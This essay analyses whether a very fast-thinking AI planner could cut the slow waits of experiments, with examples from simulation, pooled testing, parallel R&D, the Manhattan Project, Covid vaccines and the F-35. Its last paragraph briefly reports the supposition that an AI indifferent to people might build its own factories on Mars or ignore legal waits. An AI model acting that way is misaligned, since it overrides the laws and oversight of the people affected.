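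*If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of robots, which AI systems sometimes learn to control purely in simulation. A simulated robot usually differs slightly from the real one, so a skill that depends on the exact friction of a simulated joint fails on a real joint. Developers therefore vary friction, weight and delays at random during training, so that the robot learns to cope with a range of conditions that they hope includes the real ones. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. With a real cube, the hand completed the hardest scrambles in only about a fifth of attempts. The simulation replaced an enormous amount of physical practice, but OpenAI still had to test the real hand to find out how well the skill had transferred.

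Kelly objects that simulations must be checked against reality, and even his critics partly accept this. *Think Twice* imagines simulations running millions of times faster than the real world, but concedes that physical experiments will have to verify the models behind them.

Without a check, a simulation can leave the planner with mostly bad candidates. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 possible drug molecules would work. A simulation correctly passes 9 of the 10, but also passes 5% of the 9,990 that wouldn't work, or about 500. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 509 molecules that pass would work. Running the simulation again won't help, because it will produce the same errors on the same molecules. The planner also can't tell from the simulation alone that the false-pass rate is 5%. Searching harder makes the problem worse, because the design with the best simulated score is often one whose score is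 too high (the optimizer's curse).

Kelly's objection is weaker for a simulation that researchers can use many times. They have to wait for validation once, and can then test thousands of similar designs without waiting again. The validating experiments may already be finished. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP ask competitors to predict the shapes of proteins from their amino-acid sequences, using proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's predictions closely matched the results of experiments that the laboratories were doing anyway.

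Validating a simulation takes longest when it predicts a slow process that nobody has recorded. If a simulation predicts that a drug will extend human life by ten years, and no existing records bear on the prediction, a direct test takes many years. Validation also shows that a model is accurate only under the conditions people have checked. A model that predicts natural proteins well may do much worse on proteins unlike any in nature, which are often the ones a designer wants.

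A recent protein-design experiment measured the gap between computed and real success. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and code. The figures here come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid chains and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, though from a separate experiment.

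If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of success, a laboratory needs to test about 26 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 1%, it would need to test 299. Better design therefore makes the batch much smaller and can save whole rounds of testing, but the laboratory still has to run at least one round.

The second experiment had much higher success rates because it started from molecules already known to work. 凤凰网 reports that the AI redesigned the binding parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) attached to their targets. So did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments (66%) of five antibodies used as medicines. These rates show how much a planner gains by staying close to something people have already tested. None of the figures shows that a protein would make a safe or useful medicine, which takes far longer to test than whether it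 attaches to a target.

### Choosing the most informative test

A planner that can't avoid testing may still be able to reduce the number of tests. Suppose a laboratory's cell cultures have started to die, and the cause is one of eight ingredients from a new supplier. To test an ingredient, the laboratory grows a culture with it and waits five days to see whether the culture dies. If the ingredients are equally suspect, checking them one at a time takes an average of 4.4 tests, or 22 days. A faster method is to put four of the eight into one culture. If the culture dies, the bad ingredient is one of those four. Otherwise, it is one of the other four. Two more tests, each halving the remaining suspects, identify the bad ingredient, for a total of 15 days.

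*Expected information gain* makes this comparison precise. If the possible explanations have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

For eight equally likely ingredients, H is 3 bits. The expected information gain of a test is H before the test minus the average H afterwards. For a reliable test with two possible results, the expected gain depends only on how likely each result is.

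| New ingredients in the culture | Chance that it dies | Expected information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1/8 | 0.54 |
| 2 of 8 | 1/4 | 0.81 |
| 4 of 8 | 1/2 | 1 |

The advantage of halving grows with the number of suspects. With 1,024 suspects, halving takes 10 tests, while checking them one at a time takes more than 500 on average.

Rereading old data helps here too. If one ingredient is 90% likely to be the cause, based on the supplier's records, the planner should test that one alone first. It will need about 1.3 tests on average, or a little over six days. If the records are worthless and the ingredient is no more likely than the others to be the cause, testing it first adds only 2.5 days on average compared with halving.

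Halving depends on exactly one ingredient being bad and each test being reliable. If each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, three tests in a row point to the wrong ingredient in 27% of cases. The expected information gain of the best test falls to 0.53 bits, so the laboratory would need roughly twice as many tests. As with Le Verrier's problem, if the real cause is something else, such as a faulty incubator, testing the eight ingredients won't identify it.

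A test with only two possible results gives at most one bit of information. If the laboratory runs such tests one after another, it needs at least three to be sure of finding the bad ingredient, though it could instead grow eight cultures side by side and finish in five days. A chemical analysis can have more than two results, so it can give more than one bit. It might find the contaminant in an hour, if the analyst knows what to look for or the instrument can detect a wide range of substances. A planner in a hurry can compare tests by how much information they give per day of waiting. By that measure, a half-bit test that takes an hour is far better than a one-bit test that takes five days.

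A planner can also use one test to answer several questions. Suppose someone wants to weigh two stones on a balance whose readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 gram. Weighing each stone once gives each weight with an error of 1 gram. They could instead weigh both stones together, then put one in each pan to find the difference. Half the sum of the two readings is the weight of the heavier stone, and half their difference is the weight of the lighter one. Each result has an error of 0.71 grams, because it combines half of each of two independent readings. Weighing the stones separately would take four weighings to reach that precision.

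*If Anyone Builds It* suggests making this kind of trade by running complicated tests whose results are hard to untangle. Untangling them takes thought, which a fast planner can do quickly. The trick works for stones because one stone doesn't change the weight of the other, but drugs can interact. If a patient takes two new drugs at once and gets worse, either drug may be to blame, or each may be harmless alone and harmful with the other. More thought can't tell these cases apart if the test didn't collect the data needed to do so.

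People already replace tests with thought when tests are expensive. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts software engineers, who try things constantly and fix what breaks, with space probe designers, who work for a long time to get each probe exactly right and fit in as many experiments as they can. The comparison shows that thought can replace some tests, though it can take a lot of thinking. Probe designers also still test their hardware at length on the ground.

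### Using faster processes

A planner can also replace a slow physical process with a quicker one. In the pump example, the ten-day delivery and the day of assembly were necessary only because the engineer wanted a new circuit board. Suppose the pump already has an old controller, but fitting the new software into it would take a person 33 days of programming instead of 8. The engineer would have no board to design, but with four days for the pump test and five for the analysis, the job would take 42 days instead of 30, so the engineer would order the board. At 100 times the thinking speed, the plan with the new board takes 15.15 days, while the plan with the old controller takes 4.4, four of which are the pump test.

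This plan saves time because it uses equipment that already exists and changes only its software. Likewise, the AI in the scenario that Kelly criticised orders from working laboratories instead of building its own. Building something new to speed up later work takes time before it saves any. If a device takes 60 days to build and cuts each test from five days to one, the planner breaks even after 15 tests. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests having a laboratory make a single bacterium that can produce every drug the planner wants to try, or a bacterium that follows radio instructions. Either might save many deliveries, but developing it would probably require repeated experiments on living cells, which are the steps it is meant to speed up.

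Sometimes a faster organism can stand in for a slow one. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes, while human cells in a dish take about a day, so ten generations take a few hours in *E. coli* and about ten days in human cells. *Think Twice* goes further and proposes chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed. Kelly is right that a human cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. A substitute avoids that pace, but, as with a simulation, someone has to check that it behaves like the human cell in the respects that matter.

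The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects very fast minds to favour digital work for much the same reason. In *On the potential of superfast minds*, Milan (2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about a mind that runs 10,000 times faster than a person's and watches a dropped teacup fall for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, so to that mind it would seem to last closer to 75 minutes.) According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, such a mind could cope partly by being virtual or very small. A digital object can respond as fast as the computer it runs on, and a very small tool moves much faster than an arm.

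In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) considers "ems", computer emulations of human brains that can run at different speeds. The size of body that an em would find natural to control shrinks in proportion to its speed, so an em at 1,000 times human speed suits a body about a millimetre tall. This is because a limb has a natural rhythm, and a limb of the same shape and material that is 1,000 times shorter vibrates 1,000 times faster. Gravity doesn't scale in the same way, so it would feel much weaker to the tiny em. Something dropped from waist height would seem to take about 14 seconds to land.

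Small size helps most when the slow step is movement or mixing. A small molecule takes about eight minutes to drift one millimetre through still water. It drifts a hundredth of that distance in about a twentieth of a second, because the time is proportional to the square of the distance. Shrinking a chemical test can therefore make it thousands of times faster if mixing is the slow part. It makes little difference if the slow part is a reaction or cell division. A millimetre-tall body can handle a cell, but many goals involve large objects, such as steel beams, that it couldn't lift.

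Distance would also slow fast minds down. Hanson estimates that ems running at 1,000 times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk naturally, even in virtual reality, and that moving goods across a city would seem very slow to them. He also argues that faster minds alone should not make the ems' economy grow much faster. He does expect it to double every few weeks, but he bases that estimate partly on how long factories take to make their own mass in new equipment. A planner that can redesign the factory might shorten that time, but it would have to build the new factory first.

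Automated laboratories speed up experiments more directly, by having robots prepare samples and take measurements around the clock. So far they cover a narrow range of work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall in September 2026 that physical ones mostly automate some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder. They can also be extremely expensive. Robots reduce the time samples spend waiting for a technician, but they don't make cells grow faster.

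### More ideas than tests

AI already speeds up the thinking around experiments far more than the experiments themselves. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did the reading, hypothesis-building and data analysis in hours, when a research team usually takes weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. People still have to test whether it works in patients, which takes as long as it did before.

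Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, attributes the difference between fields to the time and money needed for checking. In mathematics, a computer can often check a proposed solution immediately and at almost no cost, so AI systems can generate and score huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and may settle only part of the question. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, writes that in physical fields, checking the AI's output "*is* the experiment".

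Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about how AI affects their work. On average, the scientists said it saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% that it had shrunk. Hall adds that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. The team recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and all the answers are the scientists' own estimates.

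If a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests ten, its backlog stays the same. If AI helps it think of 15, the backlog grows by five a month, unless AI also helps the laboratory run more tests or rule out a third of the ideas without testing them. So for about two-fifths of the scientists, AI seems to have increased the supply of ideas by more than it has replaced or sped up tests. This is evidence for Kelly's view, at least for the AI systems of 2026 and the ways scientists use them.

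Scientists' current use of AI is weaker evidence about what a much faster thinker could do, because most of them don't yet use it mainly to avoid experiments. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time verifying the results.

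A long list of untested ideas can be useful even to a laboratory that can run only ten tests a month. The laboratory will learn more by choosing those tests from 100 good ideas than from ten, provided it can tell which are worth testing. The survey didn't measure how good the hypotheses were, though Codreanu told Gamble that many seem worth considering. He is optimistic that AI can help laboratories choose among them, for instance by scoring each one for feasibility, novelty and expected value. But about half of the scientists said that AI encourages safer projects in their own work, and a test yields very little information if everyone can guess its result.

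## Doing slow steps at the same time

A planner that can't remove or shorten a wait may still be able to start it sooner. In the pump example, the engineer writes the software while the board is on its way, which saves eight days. A planner that thinks 100 times faster would save only about two hours this way, because it writes the software so quickly. A fast planner gains mainly by running slow steps alongside other slow steps.

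If two slow steps don't depend on each other, the planner can do them at the same time. Suppose the engineer also needs a new pump, which takes ten days to arrive. The engineer can order it on the same day as the board and wait ten days in total instead of twenty.

A planner can also start a step before the one it depends on has finished. Suppose a customer orders 500 controllers, which take a factory 20 days to make. The factory could start while the first controller is still on its four-day pump test. If the controller passes, the customer gets the order four days sooner. If it fails, the factory has about 100 faulty controllers to repair or scrap.

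A planner can prepare for several possible outcomes at once instead of waiting to learn which one will happen. An engineer who isn't sure which of two board designs will work can order both at the start. One board will probably go to waste, but if the first design fails, the engineer won't have to wait another ten days for the second to be delivered.

### Sequences that are only habits

People do some steps one after another only out of habit. Suppose one of 1,024 samples is contaminated, and a test takes three days. If each test halves the number of samples that could be contaminated, as with the cell cultures earlier, finding the right one takes ten rounds, or 30 days. Each round seems to depend on the one before, because the laboratory uses the last result to choose which samples to test next.

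But it can choose ten tests in advance that don't depend on one another. It numbers the samples from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number as ten binary digits, each 0 or 1. The first test uses a mixture of all the samples whose first digit is 1, the second a mixture of all those whose second digit is 1, and so on. A positive result means the contaminated sample's number has a 1 in that position, and a negative result means it has a 0. If only the first, third and tenth tests are positive, the number is 1010000001, which is 641. The laboratory can run all ten tests at once and finish in three days. In the same way, three cultures grown side by side would reveal the bad ingredient among eight in five days instead of 15.

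This takes no more tests than halving, although the laboratory needs room to run ten at once and has to measure out 5,120 portions instead of 1,023. It is also less robust. If samples 5 and 6 are both contaminated, the results point to sample 7, which is clean. Halving would still have found one of the two contaminated samples, because each test checks the group that the last result pointed to. The laboratory can detect this kind of error by testing ten more mixtures, each made from the samples with a 0 in a given position. If exactly one sample is contaminated and the tests are reliable, exactly one of the two mixtures for each position will be positive. Any other pattern means that one of these conditions doesn't hold. Running all 20 tests at once still takes three days.

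The samples and the test are unchanged, and the 27 days saved come entirely from thinking of a better design. A fast thinker should be good at finding this kind of shortcut.

### When each result decides the next experiment

The laboratory could plan those ten tests because it could describe them all before seeing any results. In other work, each result determines what to try next. Suppose a chemist is developing a process in ten stages, and each experiment has two possible results that call for different experiments at the next stage. The number of possible experiments doubles at each stage, from one at the first to 512 at the tenth. Running them all at the start takes 1,023 experiments, of which only ten turn out to matter. The chemist can also compromise by running all the possible experiments for a few stages in each round.

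| Stages covered per round | Rounds | Experiments at once | Experiments in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 5 | 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

Halving the time takes only five extra experiments, but going from two rounds to one requires 961 more. Covering k stages in a round takes 2^k − 1 experiments, so doubling the equipment lets the chemist cover only about one more stage per round. If each experiment had three possible results instead of two, covering all ten stages at once would take 29,524 experiments.

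This is a serious limit for a planner that thinks fast but has little equipment. With three benches it can halve the time, but it would need 31 to finish in two rounds, and it can't get the other 28 by thinking. With a single bench, even the ten pooled tests would take 30 days.

A planner can partly make up for missing equipment by predicting results. Suppose it guesses each result correctly 90% of the time and runs only the experiments on the path it expects. The first experiment is certain to be useful, the second has a 90% chance of being useful and the third an 81% chance. With three benches, the planner gets through 2.7 stages per round on average, compared with two if it covers every branch. With ten benches, it gets through about 6.5 stages in the first round, whereas covering every branch for six stages would take 63 benches. Processors do something similar, called speculative execution,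 in which they predict which way a program will branch and start running that part early.

The gain depends on how often the planner guesses correctly. If it is right only half the time, it completes an average of 1.75 stages per round with three benches, and it would do better to cover both branches. Predictions are likely to be worst in new fields, where people most need experiments. Neither approach helps if the second experiment needs something the first one makes, such as a grown culture.

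### When several approaches are worth paying for

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson worked out when it makes sense to pay for several approaches at once. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through Nelson's example of an air force that wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of being a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The air force can build n prototypes at once and then finish only one, choosing a good design if it has one. The chance that none is good is 0.6^n, and so

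expected time = 40 + 30 × 0.6^n months

expected cost = 50 + 10n + 50 × 0.6^n million dollars.

| Prototypes | Expected months | Expected cost ($ million) | Cost if each month adds $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 90.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 50.8 | 88.0 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 46.5 | 90.8 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 43.9 | 96.5 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 42.3 | 103.9 | 146.2 |

The second prototype saves more money than it costs, because it often keeps the air force from finishing a bad design. A third saves time but raises the total cost, and it is worth buying if a month's delay costs $1 million. However many prototypes the air force builds, it can't expect to finish in under 40 months, because it still has to test one and then complete it.

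Scherer points out that Nelson left out building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With up to three prototypes, this costs only $80.4 million on average but takes 65.7 months. It is better than the parallel plans only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Trying approaches in turn becomes more attractive when the planner learns something from each attempt that helps with the next.

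A planner can also mix the two methods. In one of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the planner wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts with six projects and increases the number each period, reaching 17 in the last. If an early project succeeds, the larger, later batches are unnecessary.

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), an earlier version of the analysis, found the case for parallel work clearest when the planner wants a large technical advance, doesn't know which approach is best, and can build prototypes that cost little compared with the whole system. According to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), Nelson also thought that a planner with plenty of time should do more background research before starting development.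 Research at the RAND Corporation, where Nelson did this work, found that the benefit of extra approaches falls quickly beyond three or four.

A fast thinker can do much of that background research in very little time. If the research raised the chance that a prototype is good from 40% to 80%, a single prototype would take 46 months on average and cost $70 million. That is about as quick as three prototypes with a 40% chance each, and nearly $21 million cheaper. But this works only if thinking can resolve the uncertainty. If the only way to find out whether a wing will shake is to fly it, the planner still needs several prototypes. Their designs also have to differ enough that a single mistake won't make them all fail.

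### The Manhattan Project

Nelson illustrated the argument with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. In July 1941 a British committee recommended gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium by passing it as a gas through a very fine barrier, and dismissed the other methods. The American scientists found no method clearly better than the rest. On 23 May 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), their committee recommended pursuing four at once: gaseous diffusion, centrifuges, electromagnetic separation and plutonium. James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, had warned that dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

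The leaders also started steps before the ones they depended on had finished. In November 1942 they dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and decided to build full-scale plants for the other routes without building pilot plants first. On 1 December, the day before the first chain reaction, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium plant. Two months earlier, scientists had told Groves that the amount of material needed for a bomb could be anywhere from a tenth of their estimate to ten times it.

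President Roosevelt approved the plan, which included $500 million of spending, on 28 December 1942. Spending eventually exceeded $2 billion. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, nearly three-quarters of which went on the following plants.

| Route | Cost to end of 1945 | What went wrong or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Construction began before anyone could make a good enough barrier |
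| Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | The first unit broke down, and the first four ran together four months late |
| Plutonium | $390 million | The material didn't work in the planned bomb |
| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | Leaders passed over this route in 1942 and added it in 1944 |

Skipping the pilot plants was meant to save time, but it also caused a delay. In late 1943, rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets of the first electromagnetic unit, and Groves shut it down on 15 December. The Department of Energy's history attributes the failure to the lack of a pilot plant. Still, the first four units were running together by April 1944, and building and learning from a pilot plant could easily have taken longer than the four months lost.

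Preparing for several outcomes helped most with plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos had planned to fire one piece of plutonium at another with a kind of gun. In April 1944 it received the first plutonium made in a reactor, which fissioned spontaneously at five times the rate of earlier samples. By July the leaders knew that a plutonium gun would never work, which threatened to make the huge plant useless. But a small group had been working on implosion as a backup design, and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, moved its resources to that design in two weeks. The project tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945, and the United States dropped one on Nagasaki on 9 August.

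The Manhattan Project ended up combining its uranium routes. None of them was producing enough in 1944, so Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant. By spring 1945 it worked best to pass uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion and then electromagnetic separation. Lenfle argues that studies of parallel work had overlooked the possibility of combining approaches because they treated them as rivals. In Nelson's model, too, the air force finishes one design and gets nothing from the rest.

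No one can know how long the project would have taken with a single route, which would have had more money and attention. But the experts' rankings were a poor guide. By the summer of 1944 even the British had given up on gaseous diffusion, their committee's choice, and it didn't start production until January 1945. Scherer notes that centrifuges were also among the favourites in December 1941, less than a year before the leaders cancelled them. Groves's rule was to build both plants if one method was good and another promising, because "time was more important than money".

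### The Covid-19 vaccines

Vaccine developers made a similar trade in 2020. Operation Warp Speed, an American programme launched on 15 May, supported six vaccines of three types. Two of those types had not yet been used in a licensed vaccine. The programme had committed about $13 billion by the end of the year, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

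Developers normally finish a small safety trial (phase 1) and a medium-sized trial (phase 2) before starting a large trial of whether the vaccine works (phase 3). Two companies told GAO that they do this partly to limit their financial risk, since the later trials cost the most. Working in this order saves money but takes longer, which was a bad tradeoff in a pandemic that had killed about 449,000 Americans by early February 2021.

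| Wait | Usual practice | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing phase 2 data | About 6 months at one company | 3 weeks |
| Finishing phase 1 | Before phase 3 | Phase 3 began first |
| Animal studies | Mostly before human trials | Some ran during human trials |
| Large-scale manufacture | Mostly after the trials | Began during the trials |
| Gap between two doses | Set by the vaccine | 21 or 28 days |
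| Follow-up for side effects | At least 6 months for a full licence | About 2 months for emergency use |
| Infections among volunteers | Set by how fast the disease spreads | Still necessary |
| Some supplies, at one plant | Up to a week | 4 to 12 weeks |

The first four waits shrank or disappeared from the critical path. According to HHS's official summary, *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, starting manufacture early "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk". If a vaccine failed its trial, the government would lose money on unusable doses, but nobody would receive an unproven vaccine. There were some smaller sacrifices. For example, one company didn't take the time to find the lowest effective dose, and accepted that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary.

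Vaccine developers could shorten the wait for infections by recruiting more people, because the volunteers all wait at the same time. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled 43,448 people between 27 July and 14 November 2020, according to *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress*. *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group became ill, an efficacy of 95%. At the same rate of infection, a trial a tenth of the size would have needed roughly ten times as long to collect as many cases. But recruiting more people couldn't shorten the first four weeks, because the companies counted only cases that began at least seven days after the second dose, and so at least 28 days after the first.

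A planner that designed Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days out of about eleven months. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* records that scientists at Moderna and the National Institutes of Health settled the vaccine's genetic sequence on 13 January, two days after China shared the virus's genome. The first volunteer received the vaccine 63 days later, and regulators authorised it in December. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* explains that the design was quick partly because researchers had already studied related viruses.

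According to that review, vaccine development normally takes a decade or more, yet at least ten Covid vaccines had some form of authorisation by the end of 2020. Supply then became the main bottleneck. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of the year, which BioCentury describes as too optimistic by an order of magnitude. By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, against a goal of 300 million. Starting manufacture early had removed one long wait, but the factories had to compete for scarce equipment and materials.

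### When overlap backfires

The F-35 fighter is a well-known example of overlapping steps going badly. The Pentagon bought the aircraft in large numbers while still developing and testing it, which is called concurrency. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018) found that the Pentagon planned to leave some critical defects unresolved until after its decision to begin full-rate production, although its policy was generally to fix them first. Testing and the production decision then both ran late. Defense One (2022) reported GAO's warning that year that the programme was years behind in its development but still buying up to 152 aircraft a year. About a third of the planned aircraft could reach the armed forces before operational testing ended, according to Defense News' *One-third of F-35s could be delivered before operational testing is complete*.

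When a test finds a fault, the manufacturer has to fix the design and every aircraft it has already built. If a repair costs $1 million per aircraft and the factory makes 150 a year, finding the fault a year later adds $150 million. In 2013 GAO put the projected cost of such rework at $1.7 billion over ten years of production. That is a small share of a programme that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so rework alone doesn't prove that the overlap was a mistake.

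The overlap also put some aircraft into service early. The US Marine Corps declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat in 2015, years before operational testing ended. But overlap later delayed new aircraft. In April 2024, new F-35s were going straight into storage because a hardware and software upgrade called TR-3 wasn't ready, a delay that Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed to concurrency. The Pentagon refused new aircraft for a year, until July 2024, and then accepted them with limited software. Defense One (2025) reported that Lockheed planned to begin delivering combat-capable aircraft with TR-3 in 2026, three years late. According to The Edge Singapore, the upgrade was budgeted at $712 million and had gone $1.14 billion over. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that the wider modernisation that depends on TR-3 was more than $6 billion over its original estimate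 and at least five years late. These overruns include much more than rework, and concurrency was not their only cause.

The vaccine makers had fixed their formulas before they began mass production, so the only decision left after a trial was whether to use the doses or throw them away. The F-35's design kept changing as tests found new problems, and testing took years instead of months. Overlapping steps makes more sense when the first step is likely to succeed, its result will come soon, and a failure costs little to fix. A fast thinker could make success more likely by checking the design more thoroughly before production starts. It might also have finished the F-35's late software much sooner, but it would still have had to fly the aircraft to find some of the faults, and the factory would have kept building more aircraft in the meantime.

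## Steps that no available plan avoids

Some waits may remain even after a planner has replaced, shortened and overlapped every step it can. Kelly's case against rapid progress on ageing and Amodei's "irreducible minimum" both depend on such waits. An argument that a wait is unavoidable has to cover every plan available to the planner. People often describe only one plan and point to its slow step, which the planner might avoid by choosing another plan.

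### A test for unavoidable steps

A slow step is *unavoidable* if every available plan for reaching the goal includes it. We can test this by checking whether any plan still works when the step is forbidden. In the pump example, the ten-day delivery is avoidable because the engineer can use the old controller if nothing can be delivered. Running the controller on a pump is unavoidable because no plan works without it. Judging by those two plans, only four of the original 15 days of waiting are unavoidable.

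Researchers who write planning software use the same idea. In *Ordered Landmarks in Planning*, Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2011) call a fact a landmark if it must be true at some point in every valid plan. In their example, block D sits on block C, and the goal requires C to be on top of block A. Every plan must take D off C first, so "C is clear" is a landmark. They prove that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a plan exists, and no known method does either quickly in every case. Most programs therefore look for only some of the landmarks, according to *The More the Merrier?!* (2020).

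Proving that a step is unavoidable means ruling out every plan that omits it, while a single plan without the step disproves the claim. Ruling out every such plan is hard even for stacking blocks, where the planning program has a complete list of possible actions, and harder still for medicine or engineering.

The test also fails when there are no plans to check. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that if a goal is impossible, every fact counts as a landmark, because no plan exists to contradict it. A similar problem arises when nobody knows how to reach a goal. Nobody has a working plan for ending ageing, so any step counts as part of every known plan, whether it is decades of trials or a trip to the moon.

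A goal can have a minimum waiting time even when every individual step is avoidable. Suppose one plan for a repair needs a ten-day delivery and the only other plan needs glue that takes twelve days to set. The planner can avoid either wait by choosing the other plan, but the repair still takes at least ten days. Planning researchers handle this case with either-or landmarks, such as "the part has arrived or the glue has set". Two unavoidable ten-day steps may add only ten days in total if the planner can do both at once.

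### Law, tools and goals

Suppose someone wants to know what a particular rock on Mars is made of. Because of the speed of light, a radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can question a machine there and get an answer in under six. The flight to Mars takes about seven months with present rockets, but a better engine could shorten it. Whether the plan needs a flight depends on the goal. If a rover with the right instruments is already near the rock, nobody needs to launch anything. If the goal is to bring the rock to a laboratory on Earth, the plan needs a flight back as well.

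A step can be unavoidable because of physical law, the tools people have now, or the way someone has stated the goal. Whether new tools can remove a step depends on the deadline. An engine that takes ten years to develop is useless to a planner that needs the answer in two. Restating the goal helps only if the planner still gets what it wanted. For example, a biologist who wants to search a rock for fossils under an electron microscope can't use a rover's chemical reading instead.

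### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei guesses at five things that limit what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. Physical laws hold for every possible plan, but each of the other four includes some limits that a different plan could avoid.

His examples of things that move at the speed of the outside world include cells, animals, hardware and communication with people. The best workaround he suggests is a new kind of experiment, such as one that uses cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals. He thinks a fixed delay would remain, because researchers have to repeat some experiments and redesigns a set number of times to learn things they can't deduce. He expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is open to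 1,000 years of progress in that time, but is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year.

Ten years leave time for several rounds of experiments, each building on the last, while one year may leave time for only one or two. Making 1,000 years of progress in ten can therefore be more feasible than making 100 years of progress in one, even though the average rate is the same. Many projects can also go through these rounds at the same time, so a fixed delay limits how soon the first results arrive much more than how many eventually arrive.

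Better thinking can also shorten clinical trials by producing better drugs. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, such as cancer drugs that add a few months of life. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with four times the effect needs about a sixteenth as many. A smaller trial takes less time to recruit, but its patients must be followed for just as long. Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA Covid vaccines in about two months. The follow-up for side effects alone took about that long, so meeting his timetable would have meant accepting more risk.

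His example of the need for data is particle physics, where physicists have many theories and too few results to choose between them. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012. Earlier measurements had narrowed the range of its possible masses but hadn't settled whether it existed. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, saved time by building its new collider in a tunnel it already had. It still took nearly 14 years to get from approval to the first beam, and then about two years of collisions to find the particle. A fast thinker might have designed the machine much sooner, but someone would still have had to make and install more than 1,200 large magnets.

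The constraints from humans include laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. A planner that accepts the rules could help to improve the trial system or find a country with simpler rules, but it would still have to wait for people to agree. Amodei assumes an AI that doesn't want to break laws or harm people, and treats the alternative as a separate subject. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, an online discussion from April 2026, quotes an interview in which Amodei says that an AI that didn't have to care about people might go to Mars and build its own automated factories, but that there is a maximum rate of change "if we actually want to do it in a human and humane way". An AI in conflict with people could ignore legal waits, though people might respond in ways that cause new delays.

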